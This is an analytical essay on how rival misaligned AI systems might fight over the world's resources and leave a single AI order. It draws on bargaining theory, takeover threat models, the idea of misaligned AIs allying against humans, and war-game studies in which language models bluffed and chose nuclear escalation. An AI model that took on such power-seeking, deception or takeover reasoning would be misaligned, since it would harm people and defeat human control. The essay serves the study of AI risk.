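# War among misaligned AI systems as a costly route to a single AI order

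## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

War among misaligned AI systems is a hypothetical conflict in which two or more powerful AI systems, none pursuing the goals people intended, fight each other for control of the world's resources. Writers on AI risk are interested in it mainly because it might leave a single AI power in charge. Humanity would then have gone through the war and still face the same kind of ruler that a peaceful deal between the systems could have produced.

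Suppose that one AI system runs the power grid and data centres of one continent, and another runs the ports, chip factories and satellites of a second. Their developers have lost control of both. The first is trying to get as much computing power as it can for a mathematical search that nobody requested. The second is still trying to increase the output of a product that people no longer buy. Each needs the other's machinery, so the first shuts down its rival's factories by cyberattack, and the second sends drones against power stations. Neither is at war with people, but the fighting cuts power to hospitals, stops container ships and causes food shortages in cities. After some weeks the first system controls everything that still works, and the survivors live under whatever conditions suit its search. If the two systems had merged instead, people might now live under much the same conditions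 without having gone through the blackout and hunger.

No such war has occurred. The argument concerns future systems that could hold and defend resources on their own account, and the support for it comes from theory, models and analogy. It runs as follows:

1. Rival misaligned AI systems may fight each other.
2. The fighting ends with one victor or with a merged coalition.
3. The order that results is a lasting one.
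4. That order treats humans no better than an order reached by agreement would have treated them.
5. The war itself harms humans.
6. So, for humanity, war is the worse route to the same end.

A *misaligned AI system* is one that pursues goals its developers and people in general did not intend and would not endorse. It need not be hostile to anyone; the system with the mathematical search is indifferent to hospitals. An *AI faction* is one AI system with all its copies and dependents, or a group of systems acting together against rivals. The war is supposed to leave behind a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *Consolidation* is the change from several independent AI factions to a singleton, by conquest or merger.

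### Two claims that can come apart

The *convergence claim* is that war and peaceful bargaining among AI factions both end in consolidation. Premises 2 and 3, about how the fighting ends and how long the result lasts, supply most of this claim. The idea that bargaining leads to a single order appears only in the conclusion, in the words "the same end". But two factions could agree on a border and coexist, in which case war and peace would lead to different outcomes.

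In the scenario *AI 2027*, as *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) summarises it, the leading American system either takes over the world or forms a coalition with its Chinese rival and splits the world with it. The second outcome is hard to classify. It amounts to a singleton if the coalition can overrule both of its members, but if either could leave and fight, consolidation has not happened yet.

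Premises 4 and 5, about how humans are treated after consolidation and the damage done during it, make up the *welfare claim* that humanity fares worse if consolidation comes through war than if it comes through agreement. The same comparison can also be made where no singleton forms, by asking whether people would have fared better if the factions had reached an agreement.

The convergence claim could be true even if the welfare claim is false. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that several competing AI systems would probably be safer for humans than one ruling system, because an AI might deal with its rivals before it turned on people. The paper cites a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman profits. Humans could use the time to recover and secretly build up their strength. If one of the rivals still won in the end, the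 result would be a singleton, as the convergence claim predicts, but the war would have left people better placed than a quick merger would have. Premise 5 is therefore incomplete unless it means that war harms humans *on balance*, after subtracting whatever they gain while their rulers are distracted.

In the opposite case, two evenly matched factions fight for decades and neither wins. People suffer throughout, though an early settlement would have spared them, and no singleton ever forms. The number of rulers may matter little here, because the danger described in Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is that nearly all humans permanently lose power, whether to one AI system or to many. He points out that chimpanzees are disempowered relative to us even though no single human or human institution rules the world. Some forecasts classify outcomes in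 the same way. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, which deals mainly with rivalry between nations, puts about 17 per cent on one nation coming to dominate, 25 per cent on a lasting balance between nations and 58 per cent on existential catastrophe. It counts any order that AI systems set up after destroying or disempowering humanity as a catastrophe, however many systems share in it. These are one forecaster's guesses, and they leave open how the AI systems in that 58 per cent would get on with each other.

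The war argument assumes that every AI faction is misaligned, so it cannot use a well-known reason for preferring many AI powers to one, which is that some of the many may be aligned. *The polarity problem draft* gives this reason in a thought experiment where humanity must choose between a single superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned and a large population of superintelligences of which 10 per cent are aligned. The draft favours the population because its aligned members would act as humanity's advocates. Without such advocates, any advantage in having several AI powers must come from their getting in each other's way.

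Peace between AI systems does not guarantee peace for people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AGI systems (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) announce themselves as the world's new government. The two systems never fight each other, but people who accept their rule go to war with people who refuse it, and a large part of humanity dies. The survivors live pleasant, closely managed lives until the economy no longer needs them. The two systems then harvest the biosphere, including people, for materials and fuel. This is only a story, but it gives a reason to doubt the welfare claim's assumption that the agreed route is bloodless. A fair comparison has to count the violence against humans on both routes.

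### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom defines a singleton as having two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler, which might arise if a single moral code spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and outsiders benefited from joining.

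A government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. So a beaten AI faction that escaped into space and kept its independence there would falsify premise 2, at least until the victor caught up with it.

A singleton also need not be uniform inside. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, which contains many independent agents with their own goals. A victorious AI faction could therefore consist of a billion copies that disagree about almost everything and still be a singleton, provided that no group of them could overturn the top level. A coalition qualifies on the same condition, but an ordinary military alliance doesn't, because its members keep their own forces and can leave.

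The *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not", for several reasons. Human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and, lately, regional alliances and international bodies, a trend that, if it continues, points to a single order. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI itself could make such an order easier to create. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Some problems, such as arms races, may be unsolvable while the world is divided among many independent powers, so support for a singleton could grow as those problems became more pressing. Bostrom thought a catastrophic war might speed this up, and noted that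 both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars.

He also listed forces that work against a singleton. Widespread cryptography could make strong central control harder to establish. People might resist a singleton if its drawbacks and risks outweighed its benefits, and trying to impose one by force on a world with several strong powers could itself be damaging and dangerous. Once formed, though, a singleton might be permanently stable if its security technology let it prevent every internal challenge, which is a conditional version of premise 3.

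The historical trend is the weakest of these reasons. Political units have grown, but they have never merged into one. The League of Nations and the United Nations both left their members' armies in place, so neither came close to having the two powers in Bostrom's definition. The point about a decisive lead bears more directly on AI factions, but it fits best where one system pulls so far ahead that there is hardly a war. The hypothesis is also very broad, since "eventually" sets no deadline and many things would count as a singleton. One can accept it and still doubt that a war among misaligned AI systems would produce a singleton.

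Not everyone accepts it. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* notes that most discussion of AI, at least until recently, assumed a singleton, and contrasts this with a future in which many AI systems of roughly equal power compete and cooperate for a long time. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Citing earlier major evolutionary transitions, they call the picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" in its most fundamental assumption. That picture is narrower than Bostrom's hypothesis, though, because a world of many minds can still have a singleton if one agency among or above them has final authority.

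### How the argument came together

Bostrom's short paper already contained the ideas that war can hasten a single order and that such an order might never end. Chapter 11 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* covers multipolar scenarios, which *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, defines as situations in which no single agent takes over the world. The chapter suggests that a multipolar world may not last. A second technological leap could give one power a decisive advantage even if it led by only a few days, or the powers could unite by treaty. If they fail to agree, they might fight in some form, and Bostrom saw two possible outcomes: one faction wins and a singleton forms around the winning coalition, or the conflict goes on interminably and a singleton may never form. Premise 2 keeps only the first of these outcomes. According to the reading-group notes, the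 book's limited coverage of multipolar outcomes probably doesn't reflect any wider consensus that a singleton is likelier, and the economist Robin Hanson is perhaps the most vocal proponent of the opposite view.

The starkest defence of Premise 1 is a 2022 argument that pictures the future as a battle royale. It assumes that AI systems are single-minded maximisers, each trying to fill the universe with one thing. A system that maximises paperclips and a system that maximises pencils cannot both succeed. Nor can two versions of the same system if an update has changed the goal even slightly. If the old version maximises blue paperclips and the new one red, victory for either is total defeat for the other. Developers update software constantly, so on this view they would routinely create mortal enemies.

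Such a system also has to decide when to attack. Let *P* be its chance of defeating humanity if it attacks now, and *N* the number of AI systems that would then fight for control on equal terms. Its chance of final victory is *P*/*N*. Suppose *P* starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, while *N* starts at one and grows by half every year. After four years *P* is 16 per cent and *N* is about five, so waiting has raised the chance of final victory from 1 per cent to roughly 3 per cent. If *N* triples every year instead, it reaches 81 after four years and the chance falls to 0.2 per cent, so the system would have done better to attack at the start.

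According to the same argument, alliances between such systems would not last. In its example, two systems that both bide their time have a 50 per cent chance each. If one strikes while the other waits, the striker has a 51 per cent chance and the other 10. If both strike, they have 20 per cent each. Each system does better by striking whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 20 per cent instead of 50. But this result depends on the striker's one-point gain over a mutual truce. If the striker's chance were 49 per cent instead of 51, neither system would gain by breaking the truce.

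In this bleak picture, rival systems would have strong reason to unite against whichever one came close to winning, and even to help people defeat it. That is some comfort for humans, but it is a problem for premise 2, because there might be no victor for a long time.

The argument depends most on its assumption about goals. A system that wants a limited amount of something has much less reason to fight to the death, and two versions of one program might share nearly everything they care about. Even maximisers could prefer a values handshake to war, a deal to merge into one system that serves a compromise of their goals. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned systems would join forces against humanity, contrary to the hope that people could play them off against each other. If that is right, premise 1 fails, but humans are no safer,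 because they would face the coalition without its members having fought each other first.

Formal work on the question is at an early stage. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models one AI system facing a united humanity and leaves the case of several systems to future research. It does conjecture that if even one system would benefit from takeover, every equilibrium involves some conflict. It also suggests that one of two misaligned systems might attack humans first to gain an advantage over the other.

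*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "conflict" more broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly shared interests that falls short of the Pareto frontier. The frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Every conflict in this sense is wasteful, because another outcome would have left at least one party better off and none worse off. But whether an outcome is wasteful depends on who counts as a party. If only the two factions count, a bargain between them can be on the frontier and still leave nothing for anyone else.

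## Why rival AI systems might fight instead of settling

War destroys things the winner could otherwise have had. Political scientists treat this as a puzzle, because it suggests that two rational enemies should always be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting. If one side would end up with most of the territory anyway, the other could hand it over now, and both would keep the factories the war would have burned. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a simple model of this puzzle to ask what could stop the two sides from finding such a deal. Defending Premise 1, that rival misaligned AI systems may fight each other, requires answering the same question.

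### The bargaining range

Suppose two AI factions, A and B, both want a prize worth 1, such as all the world's computing hardware. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins. On average, then, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

If they divide the hardware instead, with a share *x* for A and the rest for B, A would rather fight when *x* is less than *p* − *a*. B would rather fight when its share, 1 − *x*, is less than 1 − *p* − *b*, which happens when *x* is more than *p* + *b*. Any division between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is therefore better for both than war. This interval, the *bargaining range*, has width *a* + *b*, the total loss from the war, so it is never empty as long as fighting causes some loss.

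With *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.15, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, and the remaining 0.25 is wasted. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.75. If A took 60 per cent of the hardware and B took 40, A would be 0.1 better off than if they fought, and B would be 0.15 better off.

The battle-royale argument for premise 1 covers only the timing of an attack, but attacking even at the best moment can be worse than settling for a good share of the prize. The lack of a police force above the AI factions explains why nobody would stop them from fighting, but not why they would choose to fight.

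Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so they can be very small for systems with unlimited ambitions. If a faction wants to fill the universe with paperclips, the loss of a few thousand data centres is tiny next to what it could win. If the costs *a* and *b* are 0.001 and 0.0015, the bargaining range shrinks to between 0.599 and 0.6015. Both sides would still prefer a deal in that range to war, but they could easily fail to find one.

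The costs *a* and *b* include what the factions lose by their own standards, such as hardware, but not human losses in themselves. If the war starved a billion people for whom neither faction had any use, the bargaining range would be the same. Fearon mentions a similar problem among humans, where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he leaves it out of his model. If a faction needed people, for instance to run its power stations, their deaths would add to its costs and widen the bargaining range. A faction that had automated everything would no longer have that reason for restraint.

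### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational sides might fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war: they hide information, or they can't trust each other to keep the deal. He thought a third reason, that some prizes can't be divided, was logically possible but weak. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies this list to AI systems and adds a fourth reason, that the two sides may make incompatible demands. He treats the systems as expected-utility maximisers, agents that choose whatever gives the best results on average by their own standards. For such agents, he believes the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. For example, both agents might settle into a bad pattern of behaviour that neither can improve by changing alone, or one might refuse to cooperate because it suspects that its rival punishes cooperators.

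The first reason is *private information*, which is anything relevant to the war that one side knows and the other doesn't. Suppose it leads A to put its own chance of winning at 80 per cent, while B puts A's chance at 50 per cent. With the same costs as before, A will accept no less than 0.7 and B will give up no more than 0.65, so they fight. The range of settlements both would accept disappears whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than *a* + *b*.

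Two rational AI systems, A and B, should find it hard to keep disagreeing about who would win a war. As Fearon notes, rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same probability, so A and B could share what they know and split the prize accordingly. But each gains by lying. If B could get better terms by announcing that it would fight to the end, it would announce this whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from the announcement.

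A might then decide to gamble. Suppose both sides agree that *p* is 0.6. War would cost A 0.1 and, as far as A knows, is equally likely to cost B 0.05 or 0.35. A could demand 0.65, which B would accept in either case, or 0.95, which B would accept only if war would cost it 0.35. The larger demand gives A 0.95 half the time and a war worth 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.725. So A makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war, although both sides are rational and agree about who is stronger.

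In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war with Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and revealing the plan of attack would have spoiled it. An AI faction that found a flaw in its rival's software would face the same difficulty. It could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but the rival would then repair it.

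Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the strength of AI systems is unusually hard to judge. Test scores don't translate into a chance of military victory, and systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Neither side would have earlier wars of the same kind to learn from. Goldstein is writing about war between AI and people, and he expects the two to interpret the same evidence differently. Two AI systems with similar training might agree more easily, but they would also have no earlier wars between AI systems to learn from.

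### Promises that a rival can't make binding

War can also happen between sides that have no secrets from each other. There may be a deal that both prefer to fighting but that one would later break. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. It can lead to preventive war, in which a side that expects to grow weaker attacks while it is still strong.

Suppose the hardware produces a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A is the stronger side now. If it attacks, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning both prizes and loses 0.1 in the fighting, so attacking is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. But B is growing faster, and by next year A's chance of winning a war will be only 20 per cent. If B would also lose 0.1 by fighting then, it could expect 0.7 from a war, so it will never let A keep more than 0.3 of that year's prize. Peace would therefore give A at most all of this year's prize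 and 0.3 of next year's. That total of 1.3 is less than the 1.7 it expects from attacking now, so A attacks.

B wants to prevent the war because it can expect to get only 0.1 from it. If somebody could enforce an agreement, any split that gave A between 1.7 and 1.9 would leave both better off than fighting. For example, B could offer A all of this year's prize and 0.8 of next year's, which would give A 1.8 and leave B with 0.2. But without enforcement, A knows that by next year B will be strong enough to take back most of that 0.8.

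Reassurance would not help much here, because A fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack by B next year. Fearon says the same of declining states. B could sincerely promise never to start a war and still demand better terms once it was stronger.

The size of the shift matters. If A's chance had fallen only to 70 per cent, B might have let it keep as much as 0.8 of the second prize, and peace could have been worth more than war. Fearon also gives a general condition for a contest that goes on indefinitely. Let *p*₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now and *p*₂ its chance from the next period onwards. Let *c* be what war costs the declining side, and let *δ* be the value of a prize next period as a fraction of its value now. The declining side attacks if

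*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

If *δ* = 0.9 and war would do the declining side damage equal to a whole period's prize (*c* = 1), that side attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to just 0.57. It would suffer the damage once, whereas the worse terms would last forever. A system that cared more about the distant future would have a *δ* closer to 1 and would fight over even smaller shifts, although such patience often helps people cooperate.

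B might prevent war by sharing the source of its growth with its rival. Fearon notes that European powers which gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the incentive for preventive war. AI factions might find this easier than states did, because research results and training methods take very little effort to copy. However, B would have difficulty proving that it had kept nothing back.

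In other disputes, the concession itself changes the balance of power. Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in 1939, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. Fearon found that this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in one side's chance of winning. Factions could trade computing time gradually because it divides into very small amounts, but the world's only factory for some essential chip would be much harder to share. Goldstein's example is an AI system's freedom to improve itself, because any compromise that allows a little self-improvement also allows a little growth in power.

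A large advantage from striking first creates a commitment problem as well, since each side is then tempted to break any truce.

### How quickly the balance could shift

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power involving AI. Models improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems may also do more and more of the work of improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. Sudden shifts are the most dangerous, because rivals may be able to keep adjusting their terms if power moves gradually. One of his historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent such a shift.

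In Goldstein's scenario, the AI side grows stronger while the human side roughly stands still. Between two AI factions, only relative strength matters, so if both become ten times stronger at the same moment, *p* may not change. The danger comes when one faction discovers something the other lacks, or when a small lead turns into a large one.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

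Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 1.9-times speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, using Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

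If one faction is six months behind another and both double their pace, the follower is still six months behind, but the gap now contains as much progress as a year used to. A leader whose AI speeds up its own research might also pull further ahead. These effects make a big shift within a short time more believable, but they fall well short of showing that a faction's chance of winning could drop from 90 to 20 per cent in a year. METR studied a single company, and mostly tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Nobody knows how to convert a gain on a capabilities index into a chance of winning a war.

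### Indivisible prizes and clashing demands

Some prizes seem impossible to share. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. He doubts that such cases explain much, because rivals can usually pay each other off, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts.

The obstacle to a settlement between AI factions might lie in their goals rather than in the prize. Fearon's model assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Suppose instead that each faction values a share *x* of the prize at *x*², so that half the hardware is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. If each has an even chance of winning a war that would reduce its payoff by 0.1, fighting is worth 0.4 to each. A faction would need about 63 per cent of the hardware to do as well by settling, and they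 can't both have that much. Tossing a coin for the whole prize would be better than war, since it is worth 0.5 to each, but the loser would have to give up everything without a fight. Clifton points out that the loser has no reason to do so unless it has bound itself in advance, so the problem becomes one of commitment.

Strong powers of commitment can also cause war. In the first example, the bargaining range ran from 0.5 to 0.75. If A reprograms itself so that it can't accept less than 0.7, and B reprograms itself so that it can't give up more than 0.55, no deal is possible and they go to war. Either demand alone would have led to peace on good terms for the side that made it.

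A faction that commits early and visibly leaves its rival to choose between a poor deal and a war. Each faction therefore has a reason to commit first, without waiting to find out what the other has done, and the result is a *commitment race*. The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Clifton argues that perfectly rational agents can crash in this way if each thinks it likely enough that the other will give in.

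He also suggests a partial remedy. Factions could make their commitments conditional, so that if their first demands clash, they move to a second procedure for settling the dispute, and to a third if that fails. This would work only if both factions included such a clause and their procedures were compatible.

### Would more capable systems always settle?

An optimist could reply that all these failures come from some lack of ability, and that sufficiently rational agents would never fight. This view has serious theoretical support. Clifton cites a result by Kalai and colleagues that applies when agents know everything relevant to their dispute. If they can also draw lots together and make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, they have a peaceful equilibrium available. (In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.) Clifton and DiGiovanni showed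 that secrets need not prevent this if the agents can disclose them conditionally. For example, one side might reveal its weapons only after the other had committed not to exploit what it learnt.

AI systems might come much closer to these conditions than governments can. Each faction could make a copy of itself and let the two copies examine each other. The copies would report back only what their originals needed to agree on terms. The factions could also build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. In the preventive-war example, such a successor could prevent B from breaking its promise.

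But even perfectly rational systems can fight, as A and B did in that example because B had no way to make a binding commitment. The theory also shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. There may be many, with different winners, and the two sides can still clash over which one to adopt.

Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable systems might lack the abilities they need to avoid war. First, a system may have to redesign itself before a rival can inspect it properly, and if this is slow and difficult, it could fall fatally behind in the meantime. Second, AI systems could be able to start a devastating war well before they can examine a rival's mind or build a successor that both sides trust. Until then, they might be little better than humans at avoiding war. Third, there may be permanent limits on verification. The only way to find out how willing a complex system is to fight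 might be to run resource-intensive simulations of it, and even then it could be hard to confirm that the rival had handed over a genuine copy.

The first two reasons apply mainly to the early years of powerful AI. Even if mature systems would settle peacefully, earlier ones might go to war before anyone had the means to prevent it. Partial progress could even do harm. Clifton notes that somewhat more credible commitments might encourage systems to make more threats, some of which would lead to fighting.

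Conflict may also not be costly by the systems' own standards. A purely spiteful agent wants its rival to do badly, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept second best. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely, but milder versions also make war more likely. Suppose, in the first example, that each faction cares half as much about its rival's losses as about its own gains. The bargaining range then shrinks from 0.5–0.75 to about 0.58–0.67. If each cares equally about both, the range closes, because destroying a rival's factory is as good as building one.

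Training could produce spite by accident. If developers keep whichever agents score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by lowering the others' scores, even if this also lowers its own somewhat. Evolutionary theorists have described similar pressures in nature. Developers might be able to remove this incentive, but in a war among misaligned systems, they have already failed to give the systems the goals they wanted.

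### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't yet observe AI factions bargaining over the world's resources, but they have put language models in charge of imaginary states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The scenarios included a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a struggle for a regime's survival.

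On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

In every game, at least one model made nuclear threats or preparations. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. When one side took nuclear action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme.

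The AI models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. In Fearon's bargaining model, a losing side should be willing to make a small enough concession in exchange for peace, so the AI models weren't behaving like his rational bargainers. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for them to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputations.

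Bluffing was common, as the theory of private information predicts. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases, and its opponents failed to adjust. Time pressure also mattered. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline, mostly because it held back, but won six out of eight with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some did so again just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

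Payne also found that players in every game about a rising and a declining power used the reasoning behind preventive war, arguing that they had to act before the balance moved against them. However, Claude noted in one of these games that the scenario text itself stated that the opportunity might not come again, which weakens this evidence.

Earlier experiments also found large differences between models. In a 2025 study that Payne summarises, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models play tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them. In a 2024 comparison that Payne also cites, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts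 in a simulated US-China crisis, and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected what the models did.

These results are weak evidence about how likely a real war between AI factions would be. The models were playing human leaders with personalities assigned in their instructions, and they had nothing of their own to lose. There were only twenty-one games, and because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. The players could also negotiate only through non-binding announcements, without the inspections and enforceable treaties on which the optimistic view depends. The games do show that language models can reason fluently about deception and closing windows of opportunity and still miss chances to settle.

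## Why a war between rivals tends to leave one winner

Two AI factions at war could agree on a border along the front line and coexist. Premise 2 therefore needs a reason to expect the fighting to continue until one faction wins or the two merge. The usual reason is that each conquest makes the next one easier, because a faction that captures a data centre can run more copies of itself there while its rival can run fewer.

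### How early gains decide a war

Levine and Modica (2016), in *Intervention and Peace*, model this process as two societies fighting over a region of at least three units of land. Each unit includes the people and factories on it, and at most one unit changes hands in each period. *Unit power* is how well a society fights with a given amount of land, which depends on such things as its ability to raise taxes and soldiers. *Aggregate power* grows with both unit power and the amount of land, and in the simplest version it is their product. A society is more likely to take the next unit when it has more aggregate power and its opponent has less. Luck also plays a part, and in some periods neither society gains land.

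The amount of land one society holds follows a *birth-death chain*, meaning that it moves up or down by at most one step at a time, with chances that depend only on its current level. At each end of the chain, one society holds all the land, which Levine and Modica call hegemony. If a society that has lost all its land can never win any back, hegemony is an *absorbing state*, one that the process can enter but never leave.

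Suppose two AI factions fight over four units of hardware, and a faction with *i* units wins the next exchange with probability

*i*² / (*i*² + (4 − *i*)²).

When two factions have two units each, their chances are equal. A faction with three units has a 90 per cent chance of taking its rival's last one and winning the war. If it loses that exchange, it is back to two units and an even chance. Its overall chance of winning is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95 per cent. If every exchange were a fair coin toss, it would be only 75 per cent. The larger faction's advantage in each exchange also shortens the war. From an even split, the fighting lasts a little over two exchanges on average, compared with four if each is a coin toss.

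The squares in the formula reflect an assumption about how decisive a hardware advantage is. If a faction's chance of winning each exchange were instead proportional to its hardware, the faction with three units would win the war 87.5 per cent of the time.

A lead is worth even more in a long war of small battles. Under the same squared formula, a faction that starts with six of ten units has about an 83 per cent chance of winning. If it starts with sixty of a hundred, its chance is more than 99 per cent, because luck averages out over so many battles.

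Real hegemonies fall, so Levine and Modica give a landless society a small chance of regaining a foothold, for example through a revolt. They write the chance of an unlikely loss as *ε* raised to the power *r*, where *ε* is a small number and *r* is the hegemon's *resistance* to that loss. *R* is the sum of the resistances on the way from one hegemony to the other, and a hegemony lasts roughly (1/*ε*) to the power *R* periods. If *ε* is 0.01, a hegemony lasts about 1,000 periods when *R* is 1.5 and about 10,000 when *R* is 2.

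Their first theorem shows that as *ε* shrinks towards zero, the region spends nearly all its time under the hegemony of whichever society has the greater unit power. If the two have equal unit power, each society's hegemony recurs. Either way, the share of time in which the land is divided approaches zero. The proof depends on the assumption that the society with less aggregate power always has a real chance of losing its next unit, however close the contest.

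The theorem describes an average over many rises and falls, but for AI factions the first war may be the only one that matters. An inefficient faction that begins with most of the hardware could easily win it. The argument relies only on the model's simpler point that no division of the hardware is stable while the fighting continues.

Levine and Modica expect that when there are more than two contestants, the weakest will keep losing land until it disappears, and that this will repeat until two are left. They admit that a small power, like the Kurds in Iraq, can survive for a while if the larger ones are busy with each other.

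*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) examines which kind of society prevails among many. In its analysis, conflict favours the institutions that produce the most state power, even though in the main example these bring higher taxes and lower welfare than other institutions would. A war among AI factions might similarly favour the one that put the most hardware into fighting, and there is no reason to expect that faction to be the most tolerant of people.

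### One power or several in history

Levine and Modica compared their theory with the history of several large regions. They found that a single hegemon ruled China for 72 per cent of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, with five interruptions. The figure was 87 per cent for Egypt between 2686 and 1069 BCE and 84 per cent for Persia between 550 BCE and 651 CE.

The two large exceptions were India and continental Europe after the fall of the western Roman Empire, which had hegemons only for brief periods. Levine and Modica attribute this to outsiders who could interfere in a region while mountains, deserts or the sea protected them from its armies. England repeatedly joined wars on the Continent on the weaker side, and invaders from Central Asia repeatedly entered India. These outsiders were fairly numerous. England's population was about 8 per cent of continental Europe's and Central Asia's was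 about 5 per cent of India's, whereas Mongolia's was less than half a per cent of China's.

Outside help breaks the feedback because each victory can bring in a new enemy. In 1950 North Korea had almost conquered the South when American forces landed and pushed its army back. Their success brought in China, and the war ended in a stalemate.

Natural barriers inside a region can have a similar effect. In the Balkans, mountains make it hard for any side to conquer another, so many divisions of the land can last a long time. Levine and Modica describe recurring conflict there that stopped only when a strong outside power, such as Rome or the Ottoman Empire, imposed peace.

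People might hope to do as England did and always help the weaker AI faction, but the result depends on when the help begins. If it begins only when one side has almost lost, it may be too late to prevent a hegemony. If it begins somewhat earlier, it can produce a *cold peace*, in which a single unit of land changes hands back and forth. Help that begins earlier still can lead to a long war across much of the region, and the fighting shrinks again only if help comes as soon as either side falls behind. In Levine and Modica's table of modern conflicts, which uses mid-range estimates from Wikipedia, the prolonged wars killed between 86 and 400 people per 100,000 each year, while no cold peace killed more than 26. Helpers would also need to be out of the factions' reach, which is hard when the factions can attack through computer networks.

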